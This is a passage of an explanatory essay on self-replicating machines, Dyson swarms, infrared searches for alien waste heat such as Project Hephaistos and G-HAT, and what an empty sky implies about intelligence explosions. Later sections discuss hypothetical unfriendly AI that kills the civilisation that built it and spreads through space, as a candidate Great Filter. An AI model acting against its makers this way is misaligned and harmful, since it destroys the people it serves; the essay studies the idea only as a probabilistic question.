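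The six hours in their title is how long launchers would need, with all the energy of the finished swarm, to send two probes towards each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. The estimate assumes that each probe carries a self-replicating machine weighing 30 grams. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, like one that Freitas designed in 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy. By the same reasoning, probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from some 2.6 million galaxies.

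### Could anyone build it?

The 31 years begin only once the automated mines and factories exist. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a fully independent self-replicating factory as beyond current technology, and suggests that perhaps only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere would build one. That would reverse the order Armstrong and Sandberg assume, in which the factories build the swarm. By contrast, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes self-replicating machines as a near-term capability.

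Nobody has built a machine that mines rock and makes a complete copy of itself from it. Bacteria and oak trees copy themselves from simple ingredients, so physics allows replicators of some kind. But no organism makes solar panels or launchers, and an industry that makes both contains many more kinds of parts than a cell does. People mostly disagree about when such a machine will become possible, and neither side has strong evidence for a date.

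Real replicators would also age or break, so each would probably make only a limited number of copies, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. That alone wouldn't stop the growth. If every machine made ten copies and then failed, each generation would still be ten times larger than the last. Growth stops only when machines average one copy or fewer, as with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor.

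Mercury is a difficult place to start. Smith notes that its surface temperature ranges from −170 °C to 449 °C and that most of its iron is in the core, with only about 1% in the crust. Getting into orbit around Mercury also takes far more fuel than for Mars. He prefers Mars for these reasons, although a collector there receives 23 times less sunlight than one at Mercury. Mercury's drawbacks make the project harder to begin, but once the machines can get everything they need from the planet, they no longer need deliveries from Earth.

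Keeping the swarm in one piece may be harder than building it. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) considers a full swarm at the Earth's distance, with orbits in random directions. He calculates that if the collectors could no longer steer, the average one would suffer a collision within about two months. Each crash would scatter fast fragments that caused further crashes, and by his estimate the whole swarm could break up within days. The time to a collision is inversely proportional to the share of the star's light that the swarm intercepts, so in a swarm that intercepts 1%, the average collector would suffer a collision within about sixteen years.

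Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty, because orderly orbits exist and the collectors would have energy to spare for course corrections. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, agree that a swarm needs constant steering and removal of debris, but think light pressure could steer small collectors without fuel. Collisions are therefore only a weak reason to think that nobody can build a swarm, though a better reason to doubt that swarms outlast their builders. If swarms don't outlast their builders, the lack of swarms today doesn't show that there never were any.

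### Heat limits speed

Heat limits how fast machines can copy themselves, because faster replication gives off more of it. Freitas studied this limit for "global ecophagy", or grey goo, the conversion of all life on Earth into microscopic self-copying machines. He assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down and every new part went to work immediately, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in just over two hours. Winds would take weeks to carry the machines round the world from one place, but someone could release them in many places at once.

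Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas estimated that making each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. The machines would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4 °C, or about seven months if the average temperature rose to 27 °C. In the faster case, they would reach the heat limit when they weighed only 0.001% as much as all life, with some 17 doublings left. Each doubling after that would take about twice as long as the one before, so growth would change from exponential to roughly linear.

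Freitas concluded that faster replicators would be easier to notice and that careful monitoring would give people time to respond. It is basic physics that faster replication gives off heat faster, but his conclusion also depends on someone having a defence ready and on the machines wasting as much energy as he assumed. A method that used a thousandth of the energy could complete the last doubling in about a quarter of an hour without boiling the oceans, though he knew of no such design.

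The same limit makes the 31-year estimate for Mercury look too optimistic, because Armstrong and Sandberg's five assumptions place no limit on heat. If nearly all of Mercury leaves in four years, lifting it takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> watts. At the 50% efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for launching their probes, the launchers would produce the same amount of waste heat. If that heat stayed on Mercury, each square metre of the planet would have to radiate about three times as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface, and the launchers would vaporise.

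Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin, or about 730 °C, would make the work take more than ten thousand years. Builders could probably work faster than this rough calculation suggests. Launchers that wasted only 1% as much energy as they delivered would cut the time to about 130 years. The departing rock would also carry away some of the heat, and a planet in pieces would have more surface to radiate from. A century to more than ten thousand years seems more realistic than 31 years, but the difference hardly affects the astronomical argument, since billions of years are available.

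How long it would take matters more to the debate over a rapid intelligence explosion. An AI that became superintelligent in a week would still have to move rock, build factories and get rid of heat, so we can't infer much about how long it would take to dismantle a planet from how fast it improved.

### Successive ceilings

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when a steadily growing demand for energy would reach various physical limits. If demand grows at an annual rate r, it reaches a fixed supply after ln(supply / present demand) / r years. For the Sun's total output, the logarithm is 30.6, so demand would reach it in 3,060 years at 1% annual growth and in 204 years at 15%.

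| Ceiling | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to boiling point | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans runs out | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to new stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

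The boiling point applies to energy released on Earth from sources such as fusion, which adds to the heat the planet already gets from the Sun. Demand reaches that point after about 14 doublings and would need about 30 more to match the Sun's full output. Further growth has to happen in space, where collectors can spread out and radiate heat from a much larger area.

The speed of light sets the last ceiling. The number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the distance, so exponentially growing demand would eventually require a civilisation to expand faster than light. From then on, its energy supply could grow no faster than the cube of time. Exponential growth must end, but this ceiling would stop it only after the civilisation had used up many stars.

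These dates are calculated from assumed growth rates and are not forecasts. The 15% rate is the recent yearly growth in demand from AI, which used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Total energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964. Starting the 15% growth from AI's own demand would delay the dates in the last column by roughly forty years. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices and more efficient computing could slow the growth long before physical limits do.

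### What does "it has never happened" show?

No known law of physics prevents machines from using most of a star's light, and an ordinary planetary system contains enough matter and energy to build and run them. But no one has yet built an industry that can copy itself without help. Nothing on Earth has had the means to consume the solar system, so the fact that it hasn't happened is weak evidence about what future machines could do. Similarly, no one had put a satellite into orbit by 1956, and the first one launched in 1957.

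In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that nothing in physics rules out travel between stars and that a single expanding civilisation would have had time to reach every star in the galaxy. Because we find no aliens on Earth, he inferred that no civilisation had done so. According to Centauri Dreams, Frank Tipler later strengthened the argument with self-replicating probes, which he thought could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Carl Sagan and William Newman called Tipler's reasoning solipsistic because it implied that we are the only technological civilisation.

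They dispute the conclusion without identifying a mistake in the timing. Physical possibility alone doesn't establish Hart's conclusion, which also requires other civilisations to exist, to get that far, and to want to expand.

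## Have astronomers seen any star system or galaxy consumed?

Astronomers have not confirmed any case of a star system or galaxy being consumed. The main way to look for one is to search for waste heat, the infrared radiation that any large user of energy must emit. Computers and factories turn nearly all of their energy into heat, so it makes little difference what a civilisation does with the starlight it captures. A structure that couldn't radiate this heat away would get hotter until it melted. Dyson suggested such a search in 1960, and it can succeed even if the civilisation isn't trying to communicate.

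### What a captured star would look like

The Sun's surface is about 5,800 kelvin and shines most strongly in visible light, at a wavelength of half a micrometre. A structure at 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, shines most strongly in the mid-infrared, at about ten micrometres. If a swarm captured 90% of the Sun's light and radiated it at 300 kelvin, distant astronomers would see a star with a tenth of the Sun's visible brightness and far more infrared than an ordinary star emits.

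A partial swarm is much easier to notice in the infrared than in visible light. A swarm that captured a tenth of the Sun's light (a covering fraction of 10%) would make the Sun look only 10% dimmer. But the Sun emits so little of its light at long wavelengths that the same swarm, at 300 kelvin, would make it about sixty times brighter at 12 micrometres.

A swarm's temperature depends on its distance from the star. A complete sphere round the Sun would be at roughly 390 kelvin at the radius of the Earth's orbit, and at 100 kelvin between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. Temperature matters because most of the recent searches use data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, therefore considered swarms between 100 and 1,000 kelvin that block 1% to 90% of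 their star's light. A colder swarm would give off most of its heat at wavelengths too long for WISE.

Dust causes most of the difficulty because grains around a star also absorb starlight and radiate it as heat. In the model used in *Project Hephaistos II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), a swarm looks identical to a thin disc of dust with the same temperature and covering fraction. Brightness measurements can therefore identify candidates but can't prove that any of them is artificial.

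### Upper limits from look-alikes

Earlier searches for single Dyson spheres relied on a catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources from the 1980s. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, combines WISE data with measurements from Gaia, a European satellite that recorded the distances and visible brightness of more than a billion stars. For the project's first paper, the astronomers calculated where stars with swarms would fall on charts of brightness and colour, then counted the real stars that fell there. To be counted, a star had to match the model at all four WISE wavelengths.

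Among about 270,000 stars within 100 parsecs (326 light years), fewer than about 2 in 100,000 could have a 300-kelvin swarm that captures 90% of their light. Among about 290 million stars within 5 kiloparsecs (about 16,000 light years), the limit is about 8 in 10,000.

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of Dyson spheres could well be zero. The limit of 2 in 100,000 is about five stars in the nearby sample, and the limit of 8 in 10,000 is about 230,000 stars in the larger one. Suazo and colleagues counted every star whose colours they couldn't distinguish from those of a Dyson sphere, including young stars still surrounded by dust. The limits are weaker for less complete swarms, because more natural objects resemble them, and for distant stars, because WISE can't detect faint infrared sources.

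### Seven candidates

In the second paper, Suazo and colleagues examined individual stars more closely. They started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs and kept the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres without obvious contamination. They compared each one with 220,745 simulated stars whose swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars fitted one of the simulations well.

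They then used a neural network to help discard stars in dusty nebulae. They also removed stars with other signs of a natural explanation or with weak infrared signals, and inspected images of the rest by eye. Seven stars remained, labelled A to G. All were M dwarfs, the small, cool type that makes up most of the galaxy's stars. In the models that best fit the data, the swarms captured 7% to 17% of the starlight.

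Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos III*, checked whether the stars were unusual. They added three stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. All ten had normal masses, sizes and temperatures for mature M dwarfs. The five with spectra showed no sign of gas falling onto them, which is common in young systems. This made the infrared signals hard to explain by dust, because astronomers have found extremely dusty discs round some mature Sun-like stars but not round mature M dwarfs.

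The infrared could also come from something behind the star. WISE blurs together objects within about 6 arcseconds of each other at 12 micrometres, and within about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some galaxies have a central black hole surrounded by so much hot dust that they are faint in visible light but bright in the mid-infrared. If one of them lies behind an M dwarf, Gaia records only the star, while WISE records the star and the galaxy as a single object.

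Radio observations supported this explanation. In 2024 Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources near candidates A, B and G, which are M dwarfs, a type of star that rarely emits detectable radio waves. Sharper radio images in 2025 showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then searched older images of the other nine and compared each star's position, corrected for its motion across the sky, with the centre of the infrared emission. A probable galaxy lies 3.6 arcseconds from candidate C but only 0.4 arcseconds from the centre of the 12-micrometre emission.

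The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in July and September 2025. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and billions of light years behind it. Star D supplies only about 2% of the light at 15 micrometres. A swarm at the temperature suggested by the earlier models would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images. The separate sources in the images therefore can't be swarms. The stars showed no infrared excess wherever the astronomers could separate their light from that of the galaxies.

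| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy about one arcsecond away |
| G | Sharp radio images show an active galaxy more than five arcseconds away |
| B | A radio source and the infrared emission coincide about three arcseconds from the star |
| C | A probable galaxy lies at the centre of the infrared emission |
| A | A radio source typical of an active galaxy lies almost exactly behind the star |
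| F, H, J | Marginal signs in older images |
| I | No obvious sign in older images |

Webb found a galaxy behind candidate D that was not obvious in older images. Candidate I, which may seem the strongest candidate left, could also have a background galaxy that the older images missed. Korn and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten stars, and say observations to confirm this are under way.

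Suazo and colleagues considered this explanation in 2024 and judged that it could account for only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 1.2 in 100,000 stars have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars may have been bright enough to detect only because a galaxy was behind them. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about sixty cases.

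Sixty is too high because later steps in the search would have removed many of these galaxies, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate. Explaining all seven candidates would require at least 0.5 suitable galaxies per square degree of sky, about sixteen times the measured density of the brighter galaxies of this kind. The galaxies behind the candidates are mostly fainter, and fainter galaxies are more common, so Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could still explain all seven. This seems right, especially since seven stars out of five million is only about one in 700,000, and astronomers should expect some very unlikely alignments in a sample that large.

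### Whole galaxies

A civilisation that spread from star to star could become visible from other galaxies. A Type III civilisation, on the scale Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, uses about as much power as all the stars in a galaxy emit. The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used WISE to look for such civilisations.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith et al., 2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies. None emitted enough mid-infrared light for a civilisation to be capturing more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. Fifty emitted enough for the figure to exceed 50%, but dust could also explain the emission. One of the fifty was Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies in which rapid star formation heats large amounts of dust. Part II of the series (Wright et al., 2014) had concluded that very few galaxies, if any,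 could be turning more than 40% of their starlight into waste heat.

If a search of N galaxies finds none of a certain kind, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all similar galaxies are of that kind. If the share were higher, more than 95% of samples of N galaxies would include at least one. For 100,000 galaxies, the limit is about 3 in 100,000, but it applies only to civilisations that capture more than 85% of their galaxy's starlight.

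Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, applied the same rule to a later sample of roughly 20,000 nearby galaxies and reported that waste heat from swarms between 150 and 600 kelvin could make up no more than 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that these percentages don't apply to individual galaxies, because Huang and colleagues divided a typical infrared limit for the sample by the brightness of a galaxy like the Milky Way. Huang and colleagues also left out galaxies with the infrared colours of rapid star formation or an active black hole, which could have removed a real Type III civilisation.

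Curtis and colleagues modelled the light from a smaller sample of 129 galaxies at up to 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared. The model accounts for stars, dust, any active black hole and a possible swarm at the same time. The visible and ultraviolet light shows roughly how much dust there should be and how strongly the stars heat it, so the astronomers can estimate how much of the infrared is natural. A swarm would also have to remove as much energy from the starlight as it adds to the infrared.

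They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the real data, each capturing from zero to 50% of a galaxy's starlight. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have old stars and little dust, the method detected half of the swarms that captured 4% to 5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies like ours, a swarm had to capture about 20% to have the same chance of being detected.

None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. For 29 quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight a swarm could be absorbing was below 0.3%. The limit was much weaker, at 50% to 70%, for some dusty galaxies with active black holes, because dust heated by a black hole can look like a swarm. In the galaxy M77, such dust led the model to attribute 18% of the starlight to a swarm. The figure fell to 10% when the astronomers left out the galaxy's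 centre, and they think stray light from the black hole explains the remaining 10%.

Because their sample is small, Curtis and colleagues can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have 300-kelvin swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. For swarms capturing 5%, the limit is 14.6%. Larger searches have ruled out almost total capture in nearly all the galaxies they covered, but this more sensitive search covered too few to show that partial capture is rare.

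### What "no known process has consumed a star system" rests on

Ageing stars swallow their inner planets, and black holes sometimes tear whole stars apart, so it is literally false that no star system has been consumed. But we know of no star or galaxy from which machines, or anything else that copies itself, have captured a large share of the light. We know this directly about the Sun. For other stars, the best evidence is the Hephaistos search, which found no convincing case among five million stars within about a thousand light years. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so the search covered at most one in twenty thousand of them. It also discarded doubtful cases, which would probably have included any real Dyson sphere inside a dusty nebula.

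In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of proposed signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) argue that Hart and Tipler were wrong to infer that we are alone, because astronomers have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits. They add that erosion and crustal movement would probably have destroyed any artefacts on Earth older than about four million years.

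The objection that we could have missed alien machines is a good one for small or inactive probes, since one could be in the asteroid belt today. It is weaker for machines that consume stars, because a swarm that captures a tenth of a star's light is hard to hide from an infrared telescope, at least nearby. Still, the surveys would miss several kinds of consumption.

A civilisation could use many stars without using much of its galaxy's light. If a galaxy has 100 billion equally bright stars, a limit of 0.3% of its light still allows for 300 million completely enclosed stars. In real galaxies, most of the light comes from the few brightest stars. Curtis and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Lacki, which notes that small stars are far more numerous and last much longer, making them better long-term energy supplies. A civilisation that enclosed only the dimmest stars could enclose most of a galaxy's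 stars while capturing little of its light.

Searches with WISE could also miss cold swarms. A colder swarm can extract more useful work from the same starlight, but it needs far more surface to get rid of the heat. At 50 kelvin, it would need about 1,300 times as much radiating area as at 300 kelvin. In 2016 Lacki looked for whole galaxies enclosed in screens barely warmer than empty space and found none among roughly three million. That search doesn't rule out partial swarms that are too cold for WISE to detect but warmer than those screens.

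Machines could also take a planetary system apart without capturing much starlight. The surveys look for missing light, so they wouldn't detect the loss of a few small planets or asteroids. Even a large swarm would look fainter in the infrared if it sent much of its energy away in another form, such as a laser beam. Suazo and colleagues assume in their models that nearly all of the energy leaves as heat.

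Wright and colleagues, in part I of the G-HAT series (2014), discuss the possibility that only civilisations with modest energy needs last long. A null result can't rule this out, and null results from more sensitive searches would make it look more likely. They suggest that short-lived civilisations with very high energy use might still be visible in the combined light of a galaxy, but this depends on how long they last. If every star had a complete swarm for one million years out of ten billion, swarms would capture only about 0.01% of the galaxy's light at any given moment, far below what anyone can detect.

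Finally, astronomers see stars and galaxies as they were when their light left them. The light from the Hephaistos candidates left less than a thousand years ago, but light from the far side of the Milky Way takes tens of thousands of years to arrive. M77 is about 46 million light years away, so if machines had begun to enclose its stars forty million years ago, astronomers would not see any change yet.

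## What does an untouched sky tell us about an intelligence explosion?

A small probability model shows how strongly an empty sky counts against intelligence explosions. Let N be the number of civilisations that reached our stage early enough, and near enough, for us to see what became of them. Let f be the chance that any one of them leads to visible expansion, meaning growth across stars or galaxies on a scale that our telescopes would notice. If their fates are independent, the chance of an empty sky is:

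(1 − f)<sup>N</sup>

If f is 0.1, this chance is 35% for ten civilisations, 0.5% for fifty and about 2 × 10<sup>−46</sup> for a thousand. So if we knew that many civilisations had come before us, an empty sky would be overwhelming evidence against a high f. But if N is 0, the chance is 1 for every value of f, so an empty sky is no evidence about what civilisations like ours go on to do.

### A worked case

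Suppose N is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, and f is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. That makes four equally likely possibilities.

| Possibility | Chance before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Chance after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0, f = 0 | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| N = 0, f = 0.1 | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| N = 1,000, f = 0 | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| N = 1,000, f = 0.1 | 25% | 2 × 10<sup>−46</sup> | Practically 0 |

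The empty sky eliminates only the last possibility. An empty sky is certain if f is 0 and has a probability of one half if f is 0.1, so the evidence favours f = 0 by only 2 to 1. This raises the probability that f is 0 from 50% to 67%. The probability that N is 0 rises by the same amount, because the sky would look equally empty if there were nobody to expand.

More civilisations or a higher f wouldn't strengthen the evidence. With a million civilisations and an f of 0.99, the ratio would still be 2 to 1. Whatever f is, the chance of an empty sky is at least the chance that N is 0, since nobody expands if nobody exists, and at most 1. So if our estimates of N and f are independent, the evidence can't favour one value of f over another by a factor of more than 1 divided by the prior chance that N is 0. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* similarly argues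 that if there is a substantial chance that some early step stops nearly all life, we can't learn much about later steps from the silence.

The ratio is even smaller if we compare f = 0 with a low value of f. If f is 0.001, the sky stays empty 37% of the time even with a thousand civilisations, and the evidence favours f = 0 by only about 1.5 to 1.

The model also covers only expansion that we would notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread between stars without giving off much waste heat, so the absence of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nothing is spreading. If there is a 50% chance that expanding machines are always this quiet, the evidence against expansion of any kind in the worked case falls from 2:1 to 1.33:1.

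### How likely is it that nobody came before us?

The strength of the argument therefore depends on the prior chance that N is 0. We must estimate this chance without using the empty sky, or we would count the same evidence twice.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, calculated such a chance from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears and the average lifetime of a civilisation. Most people use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues think these single guesses create the Fermi paradox by hiding how little anyone knows about some factors.

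"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an invented example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about a hundred civilisations. An empty galaxy would then be nearly impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

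The real uncertainty is much wider. For the origin of life, Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude, centred optimistically on one origin per suitable planet. They made a separate estimate by recombining other researchers' published guesses for each factor.

| Method | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Most that silence can favour one f over another | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | Most that silence can favour one f over another |
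|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined published guesses | 30% | 3.3 to 1 | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| Their own distributions | 52% | 1.9 to 1 | 38% | 2.6 to 1 |

These limits favour the sceptic in one respect, since astronomers have not searched the whole observable universe. But Sandberg and colleagues' N counts the civilisations that are detectable now, whereas the N in this model counts all those that ever reached our stage in time, including those that later died out. If we keep their distributions but replace a civilisation's lifetime with the ten billion years in which civilisations could have arisen, the chance that we are alone falls to about 44% for the galaxy and 36% for the observable universe. The limits rise only slightly, to 2.3 and 2.8 to 1.

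The bigger uncertainty is the width of the distribution for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues justify it by the many chemical steps that nobody yet understands, and they show that the result holds under large changes to the other factors. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32%. But someone confident that life starts easily might put the chance that N is 0 at 1%, and the silence could then count as evidence by up to 100 to 1. Even the recombined guesses give an uncertainty range of 0.2% to 20% for the observable universe, so the limit could be anywhere between 5 to 1 and 500 to 1. Finding microbes with a separate origin on another planet would therefore strengthen the argument from silence more than another empty survey would.

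Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare. When they accounted for various searches and the absence of settlers, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of at most about two. An observation that could have several causes mostly changes our view of the cause we knew least about, and we know much less about the origin of life than about the later factors. Sandberg and colleagues call the silence very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct or whether interstellar travel is possible.

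### Does silence count against hostile AI in particular?

The 2013 LessWrong discussion *The Fermi paradox as evidence* began with the argument that the empty sky is evidence against unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. An AI whose only goal is to grow can take whatever it finds, whereas a friendly AI has more rules to follow, such as leaving inhabited planets alone. Unfriendly AIs should therefore be more visible, and their absence more surprising.

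The main reply was that the absence of visible aliens is equally strong evidence against any expanding civilisation, biological or machine. One participant compared three futures: humanity builds a friendly AI, humanity builds an unfriendly one, or nobody ever builds an AI capable of an intelligence explosion but people settle the stars anyway. If other civilisations near enough to us had done any of these, we would have noticed. A friendly AI would also have reasons to expand quickly, because its makers would probably want to use the galaxy's resources and stop hostile AIs from getting them first. Sparing inhabited planets would hardly slow it down, since most planets seem to be lifeless.

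Some participants agreed with part of the original claim, that evolution might give a species a preference for restraint or for respecting others' territory, and that an AI serving such a species would inherit it. An AI with arbitrary goals would be less likely to have such a preference. But they thought this difference did little to explain the silence if both kinds of AI nearly always expanded.

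An empty sky is practically no evidence about which kind of AI is more common if there is a substantial chance that nobody came before us. Suppose unfriendly AIs expand visibly 99% of the time and friendly ones 90% of the time. If three civilisations came before us, the chance of an empty sky is one in a million if all three built unfriendly AIs and one in a thousand if all three built friendly ones. If there is also an even chance that nobody came before us, the total chance of an empty sky is 50.00005% in the first case and 50.05% in the second.

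Kruel inferred from the lack of visible paperclip maximisers that hostile AI might not be the most dangerous risk we face. The 2013 reply undermines most of that inference, because the lack of visible human-like civilisations would equally suggest that we won't settle the stars. One participant added that the Great Filter might consist of many steps rather than a single improbable one. If forty steps each had a 50% chance of success, only about one planet in a trillion would pass them all.

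### Why an expanding AI can't be the Great Filter

An AI that kills the civilisation that built it is still there afterwards. If it then spreads through space, we should see the AI instead of its makers. This is a problem for explaining the silence by the proposal in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, by the astronomer Michael Garrett, that artificial superintelligence could be the Great Filter.

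Katja Grace made this point in 2010 while finishing an undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter. Hanson credited her with it in *Beware future filters*, where he wrote that if powerful unfriendly AI were part of the filter, "we'd see the paperclips out there." The same reasoning excludes fast-spreading grey goo. This left Hanson with dangers that could end a civilisation without producing anything visible, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change and a totalitarian world government that stops growth.

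None of the more than 10<sup>20</sup> stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so Hanson put the odds against any one star doing so at 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 or worse. He calculated that if even a tenth of that filter, measured in powers of ten, lay ahead of us, our own chance of expanding would be below 1%. He thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

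*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a tension between two worries that often go together. The more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect an expanding AI, because many civilisations must have reached our stage without producing one. Greater confidence that AI will take over and expand should likewise make us think that the filter is behind us and that few civilisations ever got this far. The two beliefs can't both be true, as the table for the worked case also shows. If N is 1,000, an empty sky makes it almost certain that f is 0, but if N is 0, it leaves the probabilities of the two values of f unchanged.

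Grace's argument is sound, but it covers only AI that expands visibly. It doesn't exclude an AI that kills everyone and then stops, or one that destroys the industry it depends on. Garrett's proposal could be true of AIs like those, but they would have to be extraordinarily reliable to explain an empty sky. If they destroyed 99% of a thousand civilisations, ten would be left, and if each had an even chance of expanding, the chance of an empty sky would be only about one in a thousand. If N is 0, the argument also doesn't reassure people on Earth about an AI takeover, because no earlier civilisation has tested what AI does.

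### A fast explosion and a slow one leave the same sky

A difference of a few centuries in the length of an intelligence explosion hardly matters when signs of it could take a billion years to reach us. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, treat even the time that machines need to reproduce and launch new probes as negligible compared with the travel time between galaxies.

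There is also a more basic difficulty with using the sky against explosions. The f in the model covers every route to visible expansion, with or without an intelligence explosion. Call the share of civilisations that have an explosion x, and suppose those civilisations expand with chance a and the rest with chance b. Then:

f = xa + (1 − x)b

If a and b are equal, x drops out, and the sky gives us no evidence about how common explosions are. It gives us evidence only if civilisations that never have an explosion rarely expand.

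With the earlier odds for N and a = 0.1, we can compare a universe in which every civilisation has an intelligence explosion with one in which none does. If civilisations without an explosion never expand, the empty sky favours the second universe by 2 to 1. The ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1 if one in a thousand of them expands, and to practically 1 to 1 if one in a hundred does.

A sceptic would therefore need to show that, without an intelligence explosion, a civilisation would almost never spread to other stars, even given billions of years. This is hard to reconcile with the calculations of Dyson and of Armstrong and Sandberg, which rely on steady growth and self-copying factories and don't need a sudden superintelligence. Even if the argument succeeded, it would count against slow intelligence explosions as well as fast ones.

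### Would we see an expanding civilisation before it reached us?

Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away sends out machines at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its machines a billion years later, so astronomers here have a billion years to notice it. At 99% of the speed of light, they have only about ten million years. Fast expansion therefore gives little warning, and once the machines arrive, a civilisation like ours can no longer arise here.

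In Olson and Ord's model, if civilisations expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, a share v<sup>3</sup> of those whose light could have reached us would already be here. The remaining 1 − v<sup>3</sup> would be visible but still on their way.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Share already here | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
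| 80% | 51% | 49% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

If ten civilisations were expanding at 99% of light speed and none had reached us, we would see only 0.3 of them on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 74%. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* explained the silence in the same way. One of them calculated that machines crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive only about a hundred years after their own light.

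Others answered that near-light travel explains why we don't see a wave coming but not why no wave has already come. The formulas support this, because the chance that nobody has reached us multiplied by the chance that nobody is visible on the way gives a product that doesn't depend on speed. Faster expansion makes the empty sky less surprising only by making our unoccupied planet more surprising. So near-light travel weakens the evidence from telescopes, but it weakens the whole argument only if our being here shouldn't count as evidence.

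Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a theory on this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a speed common to all such civilisations, visibly changes the space it controls, lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it, and prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there. They infer that grabby civilisations exist from the fact that humanity seems to have appeared very early.

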